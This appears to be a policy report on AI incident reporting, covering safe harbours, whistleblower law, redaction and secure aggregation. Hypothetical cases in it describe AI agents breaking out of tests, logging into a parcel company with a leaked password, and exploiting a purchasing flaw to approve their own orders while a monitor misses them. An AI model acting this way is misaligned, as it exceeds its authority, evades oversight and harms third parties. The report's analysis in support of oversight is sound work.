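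Based on these accounts, the request would protect Hugging Face, as the victim of an attack, more clearly than it would protect OpenAI. The narrower reading is more likely because Reuters had an official statement, while Eastland had a single anonymous source.

A White House memo of 7 December, also on cybersecurity, directs agencies to "immediately review their existing policies and authorities" on vulnerabilities, incidents and reporting, according to *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026). *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (Stan, 2026) reports that the memo covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose, and that companies must still fix the flaws they report. Agencies are expected to propose ways to ease liability, so a company that reported an incident the day after the memo could not yet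 count on any particular protection.

A federal agency can decide not to punish a company, but it can't waive a patient's right to sue or control what state prosecutors do. Only legislators can limit those claims, and a company may fear them much more than a regulator's fine.

Suppose a developer discovers a control incident that no outsider knows about. If it reports, it expects a $1 million fine and $4 million in lawsuits. If it says nothing, the incident has a 10% chance of becoming public anyway, in which case the concealment would raise the total cost to $20 million.

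| | Average cost of silence | Cost of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| No safe harbour, 10% chance of discovery | $2 million | $5 million |
| Fine waived, 10% chance of discovery | $2 million | $4 million |
| Fine waived, 25% chance of discovery | $5 million | $4 million |

In this example, the waiver changes the company's decision only if outsiders are more likely to discover the incident. Pilots are in the third position because a controller may already have noticed their mistake. Audits, outside researchers and better ways to trace an agent to its operator would put AI companies in the same position. Governments should therefore introduce such checks along with a safe harbour, rather than rely on the safe harbour alone.

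### Keeping reports out of the public record and the courtroom

Public-records laws let anyone ask a government agency for its documents, so without an exemption, a journalist or competitor could request every incident report a company had sent to the state. New York's RAISE Act has an exemption similar to California's. Such an exemption is easy for officials to apply and removes one reason for companies to write vague reports.

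Even with an exemption, a court can order the company to hand over its own copy of a report, and the agency that received the report can use it. But the exemption prevents the public from checking how well the agency does its job. If Cal OES received a serious warning and ignored it, the annual anonymised summary might not reveal that. The state could lessen this problem by giving an independent auditor access to the full reports.

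US health law offers stronger protection but still leaves victims some evidence. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital or pharmacy can send its analysis of a mistake to an approved patient safety organisation, and courts generally can't order anyone to disclose that analysis. The protection doesn't cover the patient's original medical record. In the pharmacy case, the chain could discuss with such an organisation why its staff had missed the doubled dose, and the family could still obtain the prescription. Legislators could do the same for AI by protecting a developer's analysis of an incident but not the developer's logs.

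### Sharing among competitors

Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Exchanging information is not automatically illegal, but it can help companies coordinate prices or output. The developer of the pharmacy's agent would face little legal risk in telling its rivals that agents misread cut-off notes. The risk would be much greater if the companies then agreed to delay their next products by six months, or exchanged pricing plans for a safer version.

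Companies can reduce the antitrust risk by sharing through a neutral body, keeping sales staff out and limiting the exchange to technical facts. The US Department of Justice and the FTC said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A company can also ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a specific plan. In a 2014 letter, the department told CyberPoint, which was planning a platform for sharing threat information, that it did not intend to challenge the plan. Such letters offer some reassurance, but private plaintiffs can still sue.

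The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further and is the main US law that protects this kind of sharing. It lets companies monitor their own systems and exchange "cyber threat indicators", which are technical details such as the method of an attack or the flaw behind it. Without the law, some defensive monitoring might break rules on wiretapping or surveillance, according to Reuters.

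A company that follows the Act's procedures is protected from lawsuits over the monitoring or sharing, and from antitrust claims over the exchange. Before sharing, it must remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. The shared material is exempt from public-records requests, and regulators generally can't use it in enforcement against the company's lawful activities. But the protection doesn't extend to the breach itself, so customers can still sue over poor security that let an attacker in.

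The Act covers threats to the security of computer systems, so it would not cover most AI incidents. The table compares three possible reports under the main US protections.

| Protection | Hugging Face reports the attack on it | OpenAI reports what its agents did | Agent's developer reports the overdose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency under the December memo | Probably, once agencies act | Unclear | No |
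| 2015 Act | Yes, for technical details of the attack | Perhaps for the same details, but not for an account of why the models attacked | No |
| California's public-records exemption | Doubtful | Doubtful, because Cal OES found the breach below the threshold | No |
| Patient safety privilege | No | No | Not normally, though the pharmacy's own analysis could qualify |

Information in the first column has the most protection because existing US law treats the reporter mainly as a victim of an outside attack. Explanations of a model's behaviour, which other developers would most like to have, have the least protection.

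In early December 2026 the Act was still in force but due to expire on 11 December, after a September funding package extended it (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035, according to a November report (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026).

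On 8 December the House introduced a bill that would fund the government until 19 March and briefly extend the Act. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) also reports that the law has lapsed a handful of times in two years. Stan writes that Congress let the protections lapse in January, but later extensions had restored them by the autumn. Information that companies share while the Act is in force stays protected if the Act expires. Even so, a company's lawyers will hesitate to approve a permanent exchange under a law that Congress renews a few months at a time.

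### The case against secrecy and immunity

People harmed by an AI system can't seek compensation unless they know it was involved. The pharmacy patient's family might never learn that an agent had approved the tablets if the only account was in a confidential file. Secrecy also leaves other patients unable to avoid a faulty service. GovAI points out that the public knows of this year's breakouts only because researchers, government evaluators, AI firms and the companies attacked disclosed them. Under a scheme that rewarded confidential reports, some of those disclosures might have gone to an official instead.

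Immunity could also weaken the main deterrent the US government has chosen. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October the White House was relying on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, although experts doubted that existing law covers agents acting on their own. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed making the developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). If Congress passed their bill, companies would have more reason to prevent breakouts, but also to hide them. If it granted broad immunity instead, companies could report incidents with little legal risk, but they would also face less liability for careless tests.

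Supporters of safe harbours can answer part of this objection by limiting immunity to companies that report promptly and fix the fault. A company that reported only after a journalist called would not qualify. The aviation rules also require the violation to be inadvertent, and they exclude accidents. With the same exclusion for AI, a company could safely report that its agent had almost caused a patient to take a double dose, but a patient who did take one would keep every legal claim.

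Delayed publication addresses much of the complaint about secrecy. Google's security research team Project Zero normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. An AI authority could likewise keep a report confidential while the company repairs the fault and then publish the facts, with a deadline so that a slow repair doesn't postpone publication forever. People already at risk can't wait for publication, so the company should have to tell them at once.

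These replies are convincing for regulators' fines and near-misses, but much less so for immunity from private lawsuits, which would deny victims compensation however quickly the company reported. A reasonable scheme would waive fines for prompt reports of near-misses and protect the company's analysis from use in court, while still allowing victims to sue and the underlying facts to be used as evidence. Some companies would still not report serious harm, which is why aviation makes accident reports compulsory.

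### Employees who report against their employer's wishes

When a company decides to stay silent about an incident, some of its employees still know what happened. Protecting employees who report matters most when no one outside the company witnessed the incident, such as when an agent breaks out of a test and leaves no visible damage.

Confidentiality agreements can keep employees quiet even after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. It dropped the terms after the journalist Kelsey Piper reported them in Vox.

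SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who warn the authorities, or a manager with power to investigate, about a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation, and inform directors every quarter. The protection against retaliation covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who came across the faked logs might not be covered, and a contractor would not be.

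California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. An engineer who reported the Hugging Face breach could argue that breaking into servers with stolen credentials is a crime. The company could reply that no person intended the break-in. The experts' doubts about how the law applies to agents would make the outcome harder to predict. A clear duty to report control incidents would also help here, because concealing an incident would then be a violation that any employee could report.

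The EU's protection is broader. Since August 2026 its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it applies to contractors and former staff as well as employees. They can report inside the company or directly to an authority, and they can go public if the authority fails to act in time or the danger is imminent. The AI Office has run an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025. But the directive protects only reports of breaches, so it may not cover someone who reports an alarming incident that doesn't breach the Act.

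Anonymity gives individual staff less protection than it gives pilots. If only 12 people had access to a test, a report that quotes its logs must have come from one of them or from someone they told. Staff therefore have to rely more on laws against retaliation, which are effective only if an employee can afford to wait for a court to enforce them.

Trade secrets are another obstacle, because a useful account of an incident may describe how a model works. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. It doesn't clearly protect an employee who describes a near-miss that broke no law. If Congress created an AI equivalent of the ASRS, it would need to extend the protection to any good-faith safety report that an employee sends there.

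## Security limits and ways to share part of a record

Even a company with complete legal protection would have good reason to keep some facts private. An account of how an agent broke out of a test can help other developers secure their own tests, but also help criminals break into other systems. Such details usually make up only part of an incident record, and there are several ways to share the rest.

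### Sorting information by the harm it could do

Six kinds of information cause most of the difficulty. They differ in who could misuse them and in how long the danger lasts.

| Information | Example | Harm from publishing it | When the danger ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched weakness | A flaw that lets agents out of a test environment | Attackers use it before anyone has fixed it | When most users have installed a fix |
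| Help with misuse | Wording that gets a model to explain how to make a poison | People copy the method | Perhaps never, if it works on models that anyone can download |
| Evidence about monitoring | A session that a company's monitor missed | Attackers, and perhaps later AI models, learn what the monitor overlooks | When the company replaces the monitor |
| Trade secret | How a developer trained its model | Competitors copy it | When competitors work it out themselves |
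| Personal data | The pharmacy patient's prescriptions | Embarrassment, discrimination or fraud | Rarely within the person's lifetime |
| Classified fact | Which military unit used an agent | A foreign government learns of a plan or capability | When the government declassifies it |

The table does not list embarrassment to the company because it isn't a good reason for secrecy. But a company may mark a whole report "security-sensitive" only to avoid embarrassment, and an outsider can't tell. A platform could therefore require a reason for each withheld passage instead of one for the whole report.

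Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything about the company's safety work: some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. An authority should be more willing to overrule the second reason, because it mainly protects the company, while the first protects the public.

### Weaknesses that take years to fix

The usual way to handle an unpatched weakness is to delay publishing it, as Google's Project Zero does for 90 days. But this works only if most users can install a fix before the deadline.

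On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced a case that doesn't meet this condition. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Nobody is known to have exploited them, so in the OECD's terms this was at most a hazard. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch can't remove them. Users have to switch to "post-quantum" methods, which rest on different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers.

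The two companies expect to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that US federal agencies have until 2030. Publishing the details after 90 days would leave many systems exposed for years. Even a complete switch might not end the danger, because adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. An attack published in 2031 might let them decrypt messages intercepted in 2026.

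Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the encryption flaws their models had found and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that they also did not name any affected algorithm.

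Some outsiders learned more than others. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed but couldn't yet give all the details. Prince advised people to assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two very common kinds of cryptography. Everyone else was told little more than to hurry. That was enough for most organisations. A bank, for example, can replace its encryption without knowing how the attack works.

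The secrecy still caused confusion. On 2 December the NSA warned of "a significant threat", but in a joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director it found no "immediate and widespread threat". Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief. They are compatible, since the NSA's warning covered the discoveries together with the longer-term danger from quantum computers. But readers who didn't know what the discoveries were had little basis for working this out.

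Readers could have made a worse mistake and concluded that the standards the NSA was recommending were the ones in trouble. Earlier that week, Anthropic had published research that slightly weakened the case for two of the new post-quantum standards, though it gave no practical way to break them. Otto presented the NSA's warning as following from that research. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses the NSA had warned about had nothing to do with the research and didn't affect the new standards. Saying this would have told attackers very little, so the government should have said it in the first announcement.

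Because the dates are secret, outsiders cannot check the companies' claim that they reported the weaknesses "promptly". An auditor could compare the dates and report whether the claim is true without publishing the dates themselves.

The companies shared more detail when less was at stake. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail an attack on HAWK, a post-quantum digital signature scheme, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, so other cryptographers could study them without putting anyone's data at risk.

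A mathematical weakness may not stay secret, because other researchers can find it too, and they learned from the announcement that it exists.

### Outside reviewers with private access

Delaying disclosure is less useful for trade secrets and evidence about monitoring, because they may never become safe to disclose. A company can instead show this material to an outside reviewer, who publishes conclusions without the details.

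Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a public version and a fuller private one. The public version includes an appendix on how the company monitors its own use of its models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the private version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

This kind of review lets reviewers warn the public if the withheld evidence is worse than the published evidence, without showing anyone how to evade the monitors. But readers still can't judge for themselves how serious a weakness is or check whether the company has repaired it.

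Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal report, so they had no independent way to find incidents that the company had missed. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR has since obtained better terms. From August to October its staff spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public from the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could tell readers that material had been redacted and whether the findings depended on it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although some redactions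 were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

An incident reviewer could work under the same terms, although that study wasn't about incidents. It also shows how a public version can mislead without containing a false statement. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares the two versions of the August report on this subject. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under two and added a caveat that the public version left out: "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

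Anthropic justified the redactions by saying the information could help other developers go faster. That could be a safety reason, a commercial one or both. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

METR has experimented with short notices about how much the hidden evidence matters. In an earlier review of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disclosed that it had seen five passages missing from the public version. It also received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, has a more useful notice stating that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to the conclusions. Incident databases could copy this, because a record with a missing paragraph is much easier to use if a reviewer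 has confirmed that the paragraph wouldn't change the stated cause.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects to relying on private judgement at all. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies seldom make standardised claims that an auditor could prove or disprove. Without public evidence, other researchers can't develop such methods. This objection is strong against private reviews of overall risk but weaker for incidents, where many questions are factual. For example, a reviewer who reads the logs can establish that an agent submitted a form on 18 July and that nobody noticed until September.

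Another concern is the reviewer's independence. METR took no payment for the November assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), but it acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. A reviewer who works by invitation can do little about that except report it, as METR did. A legal right of access would strengthen reviewers' position.

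Secrets can also leak from each reviewer. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems. In March someone stole a key to publicly available models, and in May attackers probed its network and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive and treated both incidents as near-misses. Reviewers could reduce the risk by examining the most sensitive evidence on the company's premises and taking no copies.

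### Military and intelligence use

With classified information, the law may forbid the people who know about an incident even to confirm that it happened.

The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company operates them. Article 73 therefore won't require reports about these systems, even after it takes effect in practice. The exclusion depends on a system's purpose rather than its technology, so the Act still covers a system sold to both armies and civilian hospitals.

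The US appears to have no public rule on what an AI incident record at a defence or intelligence agency must contain, though internal or classified rules may well exist. A White House framework issued by the previous administration in October 2024 required national security agencies to list their high-impact uses of AI every year and to have a process for reporting and investigating misuse, but it did not set a common format for incident records. The NSA helped write the October 2026 guide on control incidents, but that guide is voluntary.

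Older rules cover some cases. The armed services must investigate and record "mishaps", which are accidents that injure people or damage equipment, whether or not AI was involved. A drone crash caused by faulty navigation software would be recorded as a mishap, but an agent giving an analyst the wrong person's name probably wouldn't be. Intelligence agencies must also tell Congress's intelligence committees about significant intelligence failures. A serious AI failure could qualify, but the committees would normally hear about it in secret.

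The US Air Force can publish part of what it learns from a serious aircraft accident by running two investigations. A safety board promises witnesses confidentiality and keeps its analysis private so that it can find the cause quickly. A separate accident board collects its own evidence and writes a report that the Air Force can release. The same arrangement could work for AI failures whose basic facts aren't classified. For the others, the best available check is probably an inspector general with the necessary clearance, who could at least tell the public whether an agency keeps records of such failures.

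### Labels for passing information on

Companies and agencies that share sensitive information need a way to tell recipients what they may do with it. Many use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams.

| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
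| TLP:AMBER | The same, plus clients of that organisation who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The developer of the pharmacy's agent could send other developers a general warning, marked green, about cut-off notes, and send the supplier of the scanning software a full description of the fault, marked red. The October guide from NIST, NSA and CISA is labeled TLP:CLEAR, so anyone can pass it on, subject to copyright.

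The labels are quick to apply and need no special software, but they only record the sender's wishes. A label doesn't encrypt anything, override a court order or exempt a document from public-records laws. It also can't stop a careless employee from pasting a report labeled red into another company's chatbot to get a summary.

Senders also tend to choose one label for the whole document. If one paragraph describes an unpatched flaw, the entire report may be labelled red, and people who could safely have used the rest never receive it. A sender can avoid this by splitting the report or labelling each part separately.

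### One record with several views

A database can control access to each field of a record, so different readers see different versions. Suppose an AI agent buys medical supplies for a naval hospital. On 14 September it reaches the limit on what it may order without approval. It finds a flaw in the purchasing software, uses the flaw to approve its own orders, and buys a large stock of malaria tablets. The developer's monitor checks the agent's web traffic but not its messages to the purchasing software, so nobody notices for a week. A foreign government that learned of the order could infer that a ship is about to leave for the tropics.

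| Field | The public | Other developers | A cleared official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Autumn 2026 | September 2026 | 14 September 2026 |
| Event | Agent approved its own purchases | The same | The same |
| Deployer | A hospital | A hospital | The naval hospital, by name |
| Goods | Medical supplies | Medical supplies | Malaria tablets, with quantities |
| Flaw | In purchasing software, not yet fixed | Name of the software and a workaround | Name of the software and a workaround |
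| Why the monitor missed it | Withheld: evidence about monitoring | It did not cover messages to the agent's tools | The same, with the relevant logs |
| How the developer trained the model | Withheld: trade secret | Withheld: trade secret | A summary, if it bears on the cause |
| Staff who handled the orders | Withheld: personal data | Withheld: personal data | Job titles only |

Other developers get what they need to check their own monitors, and the public learns that agents have bypassed spending limits. The official has a security clearance but doesn't see the staff's names, because a clearance doesn't justify access to personal data. An investigator who had to interview the staff could request the names.

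Several of the public fields contain a vague value instead of being left blank. Describing the deployer as "a hospital" is true and attracts no attention, whereas "Withheld: classified" would reveal a connection to national security. Because readers can't tell that "a hospital" conceals anything, the platform should explain in its general rules that it sometimes gives less precise values.

Each restricted field also needs a review date. Without one, a field that an official restricted for good reason in September may stay restricted for years because nobody remembers to change it. Once the supplier has fixed the purchasing software, for example, everyone can see its name.

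Readers may still work out what a field conceals by combining it with other information. If a local newspaper reported that the naval hospital had suspended its purchasing system in September, a reader could probably match the article to the record. The platform should check the public version against recent news before releasing it. Written descriptions need particular care, because one mention of "the crew" would reveal what the other fields conceal.

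The complete record is also a valuable target for spies. It would be safer to keep the classified fields on a separate government system and store only a reference number on the platform. If the incident's existence is secret, the platform can't show the public anything.

### Sharing technical indicators only

Another approach is to share only the traces that others could use to recognise the same problem. Cybersecurity teams call these indicators of compromise. Typical examples are the internet address of an attacker's server and the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. A company can share them without mentioning its customers, its losses or how it was attacked.

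*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) considers how this could work for attacks on AI. An indicator might be the fingerprint of a model file that someone has tampered with, or the text of an instruction hidden in a document. Exact matching would often fail because an attacker can reword an instruction in seconds, so the paper also discusses ways to measure how similar a new item is to a known one. A looser match catches more variations but flags more harmless text.

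Existing collections were found to be patchy. The AI Vulnerability Database, for example, displayed 40 vulnerabilities and only 10 reports. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, was better suited to the feeds that security teams already use.

Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the US government runs a service that exchanges threat indicators automatically. Inspectors general from the intelligence community and six departments found sharing under the Act adequate overall, according to *IG Report Finds Cyber Info Sharing Works but Barriers Remain*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. But the service sent everyone the same feed, without the context or timing that recipients needed to judge what was relevant to them. Many agencies also could not move information from classified systems to unclassified ones, and some were reluctant to pass on what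 companies had given them.

A lack of context would be an even bigger problem for AI incidents. An indicator can help a company block a known attack, but it doesn't explain why an agent did something that nobody had asked for. Some incidents also leave no distinctive trace. For example, Claude sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police by using an ordinary web form as intended.

Indicators do work for faults in specific products. In the pharmacy case, sharing the version number of the scanning software would be enough. Any pharmacy could then check whether it had that version without needing to know about the patient.

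### Adding up figures that nobody reveals

For some purposes, a total is enough. A regulator might want to know how many control incidents the largest developers had last quarter, and each developer might want to know whether its own number is unusual. With secure computation, the developers can calculate the total without showing their individual figures to anyone.

Suppose five developers had 3, 0, 7, 2 and 4 incidents. One simple method has four steps:

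1. Each developer splits its figure into five random numbers that add up to it. The first might split 3 into 41, −17, 8, −60 and 31.
2. It keeps one of these numbers and sends one to each of the other four.
3. Each developer adds up the five numbers it now holds and announces the result.
4. Together, the five results add up to 16, the true total.

This works because each random number goes into exactly one of the five results. A developer that receives −17 learns nothing about the 3 behind it. (Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock, so that even very large or small pieces give nothing away.)

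MIT's SCRAM (Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement) project used encryption for the same purpose. Companies encrypted their figures, a server did the calculations without decrypting them, and the participants had to cooperate to decrypt the result. In a pilot published in 2020, six large companies learned how widely they had adopted 171 security measures. They also pooled their losses from 49 security incidents, without having to show each other their own losses, to find out which failed measures had been involved in the most expensive incidents.

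AI developers could use the same method to find out which safeguards, such as limits on internet access or rules about human approval, have failed most often. That would be more useful than the number of incidents alone. The developers would first have to agree on what to count, since one company might include every blocked attempt and another only successful breakouts.

The published total can still reveal a developer's figure. If the first four developers act together, they can add their own figures (3 + 0 + 7 + 2 = 12), subtract the sum from 16, and learn that the fifth had 4. Better encryption wouldn't prevent this, because they use only the published total and their own figures. With 50 participants, 49 would have to collude to learn the remaining figure, but only a handful of companies train the most powerful models.

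When some companies publish their figures, the others' figures become easier to work out. If three of the five had already published theirs, either of the remaining two could calculate the other's from the total without any help. A change in membership can also reveal a company's figure. If a sixth developer joined and the group recalculated the total for the same quarter, the difference between the two totals would be the new member's figure.

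Secure computation also doesn't check whether the figures are true. A developer that entered 0 instead of 7 would lower the total to 9, and nobody would notice. An auditor could first check each developer's figure against its logs, but then at least one outsider would see the figure.

### Adding noise to counts

An authority can make subtraction less reliable by adding a random error to a count before publishing it. Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for how much protection such an error provides. It requires that adding or removing one incident change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε (epsilon) is 1. The authority chooses ε, and a smaller value gives more protection but a less accurate count.

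For a simple count, the standard method draws the error from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. Small errors are the most likely, and positive and negative errors are equally likely. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, is √2/ε, or about 1.4 at ε = 1. The chance of an error larger than t in either direction is e^(−εt), so at ε = 1 about 37% of errors are larger than 1 and 5% are larger than 3.

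| True count | Published figure, 95% of the time | Standard deviation as a share of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 to 3 | Not defined |
| 1 | −2 to 4 | 141% |
| 3 | 0 to 6 | 47% |
| 16 | 13 to 19 | 9% |
| 400 | 397 to 403 | 0.4% |

The error hardly matters for a count of 400, but it obscures counts from 0 to 3. Suppose readers know that a company had either no incidents or one, and they guess whichever is closer to the published figure. They will be wrong 30% of the time. If the choice is between none and three, they will still be wrong 11% of the time. A cleverer formula can't avoid this problem, because the noise is meant to hide whether any single incident happened, which is most of what readers want to know when counts are this small.

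Raising ε to 5 would cut the standard deviation to about 0.3, but a result could then be up to 148 times as likely with the incident as without it, which is very little protection.

This noise also protects single incidents better than it protects companies. If the authority added it to the total of 16, the four conspiring developers would usually get a figure between 1 and 7 for the fifth, so they would still know it had probably had several incidents. To hide the entire contribution of a company that might have had up to 10 incidents, the noise would have to be ten times larger, with a standard deviation of 14, almost as large as the total.

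Repeated publication weakens the protection further. If the authority released the same count every week with fresh noise, readers could average the results, and after 100 weeks the typical error would shrink from 1.4 to 0.14. The authority should therefore draw the noise once and keep the published figure unchanged unless the count is revised.

Differential privacy suits common events, such as the hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users a week who show possible signs of a mental health crisis, but not breakouts and other rare, severe incidents. For those, an authority could combine several years of counts or publish a range such as "fewer than five", though readers may be able to narrow the range by subtracting other published figures from a total. Publishing a short account of each case with the sensitive fields removed is usually better, because other developers can learn more from one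 explained failure than from an inexact count of three.

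## Alerts between companies and between governments

A company whose systems an AI agent has just entered needs to hear quickly from someone who can tell it what to switch off. Other developers can learn from a redacted record of the incident months later.

### One alert, hour by hour

Suppose a developer is testing a coding agent overnight. The agent is supposed to reach only a package server, which fetches software for it. It gets past that server to the internet, finds a leaked password and, without being told to, logs in to a parcel company's delivery system. All times below are on the same Tuesday.

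| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:14 | The agent logs in to the parcel company's system |
| 02:31 | The developer's monitor raises an alert |
| 02:40 | An engineer stops the test and copies the logs |
| 03:25 | The engineer confirms the login and identifies the parcel company |
| 03:30 | Nobody answers the company's published security number |
| 03:55 | The company's night desk answers, and the duty manager reads the details back |
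| 04:20 | The parcel company disables the account and tells the developer |
| 05:00 | The developer notifies a government cyber desk, which sends a case number at 05:20 |
| 06:30 | The developer warns five other developers and the government desk of a flaw in the package server |
| 09:00 | Four of the developers have acknowledged the warning, so the engineer phones the fifth |
| 13:10 | One of them reports that it can't reproduce the flaw |
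| 15:30 | The engineer finds that the developer's own firewall setting let the agent out |
| 15:50 | The developer withdraws the claim about the package server |
| 17:00 | All six recipients have confirmed the withdrawal |

The parcel company hears first because only it can close the account and check what the agent changed. The government desk can find out whether anyone else has reported the same thing. The other developers are at risk only if they are running similar tests, so they can wait a little longer for a more detailed message. If the agent had entered a power company's systems, a second person should have called the government while the engineer was still trying to reach the company.

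*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a larger role for government. A developer would have to notify an agency immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest, and the agency could then coordinate emergency containment. That would help if the agent had copied itself to machines outside the developer's control. But the parcel company would still need a direct call, because an agent can do a lot of damage in 24 hours.

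The engineer can phone at 03:30 only if the developer has already decided that engineers may call without waiting for a lawyer. SecureWorld's *CISA, Partners Issue Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Crisis Comms* describes similar advice for operators of essential services, including settling approval paths and escalation criteria before a crisis.

### The message, the receipt and the withdrawal

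According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber incident reporting guidelines*, a useful report of a cyberattack includes a summary, a timeline, the way in, and the systems and data affected. Federal advice summarised by ExecutiveGov adds that the summary should come first, without speculation, and that the sender should state what is unknown. For the parcel company, the message would need to cover:

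- what happened, in one sentence
- the account, the internet addresses and the exact times, with the time zone
- what the agent read or changed, as far as the developer knows
- what to do now, such as disabling the account and keeping the logs
- what the developer doesn't know yet, and when it will send the next update
- an alert number, and the name and phone number of someone on duty

An alert should also make clear that it is real. When the Krško nuclear plant in Slovenia leaked coolant in 2008, officials first told some neighbouring countries about it on a form marked as an exercise.

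The other developers need a different message that explains how the agent got out and which tests to pause. It can leave out the parcel company's name. The developer would also mark how widely each recipient may share the message.

An automatic reply doesn't count as confirmation, because it shows only that a mail server is working. It is better to have the duty manager read back the account name and the times, since a mistake in either would make the company's staff look in the wrong place. The sender also needs to set a time limit for confirmation and try another route if it passes, as the engineer did with the fifth developer. A notice like OpenAI's email to a general Australian government inbox can sit unread without the sender knowing.

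A withdrawal should go to everyone who received the alert, through the same channel and under the same number. It has to specify which claims were wrong and which are still true. Here the agent did break into the parcel company, so only the claim about the package server is withdrawn, and the developers can reconnect their servers. Anyone who forwarded the warning has to forward the withdrawal too, which they can do only if they kept a list of recipients.

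Organizations that send alerts can correct a false one faster if they have written the form for withdrawing it in advance. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly warned the whole state of an incoming missile. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones, partly because it had no procedure for a false alert.

### Naming another company's product

The developer sent its 06:30 warning before it was sure of the cause, which can be reasonable. Suppose the warning leads the other developers to pause their tests for a day, at a total cost of $1 million. If the flaw is real, the pause prevents an average of $5 million in damage. The warning is worth sending if the developer thinks the flaw has at least a 20% chance of being real.

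The law may require more certainty than that. CISA's *Preliminary Considerations of Paths to Enable Improved Multi-Directional Sharing* (2021), written by the industry members of a working group, lists seven kinds of claim that a company might bring if a second company warns a third about it, including defamation, interference with its contracts and misuse of trade secrets. The group suggested that Congress protect companies that share such warnings if they have at least "medium" confidence in the information. Protection against defamation claims would require "high" confidence, meaning several good sources or one highly reliable one. A 20% chance would probably not reach even the medium level.

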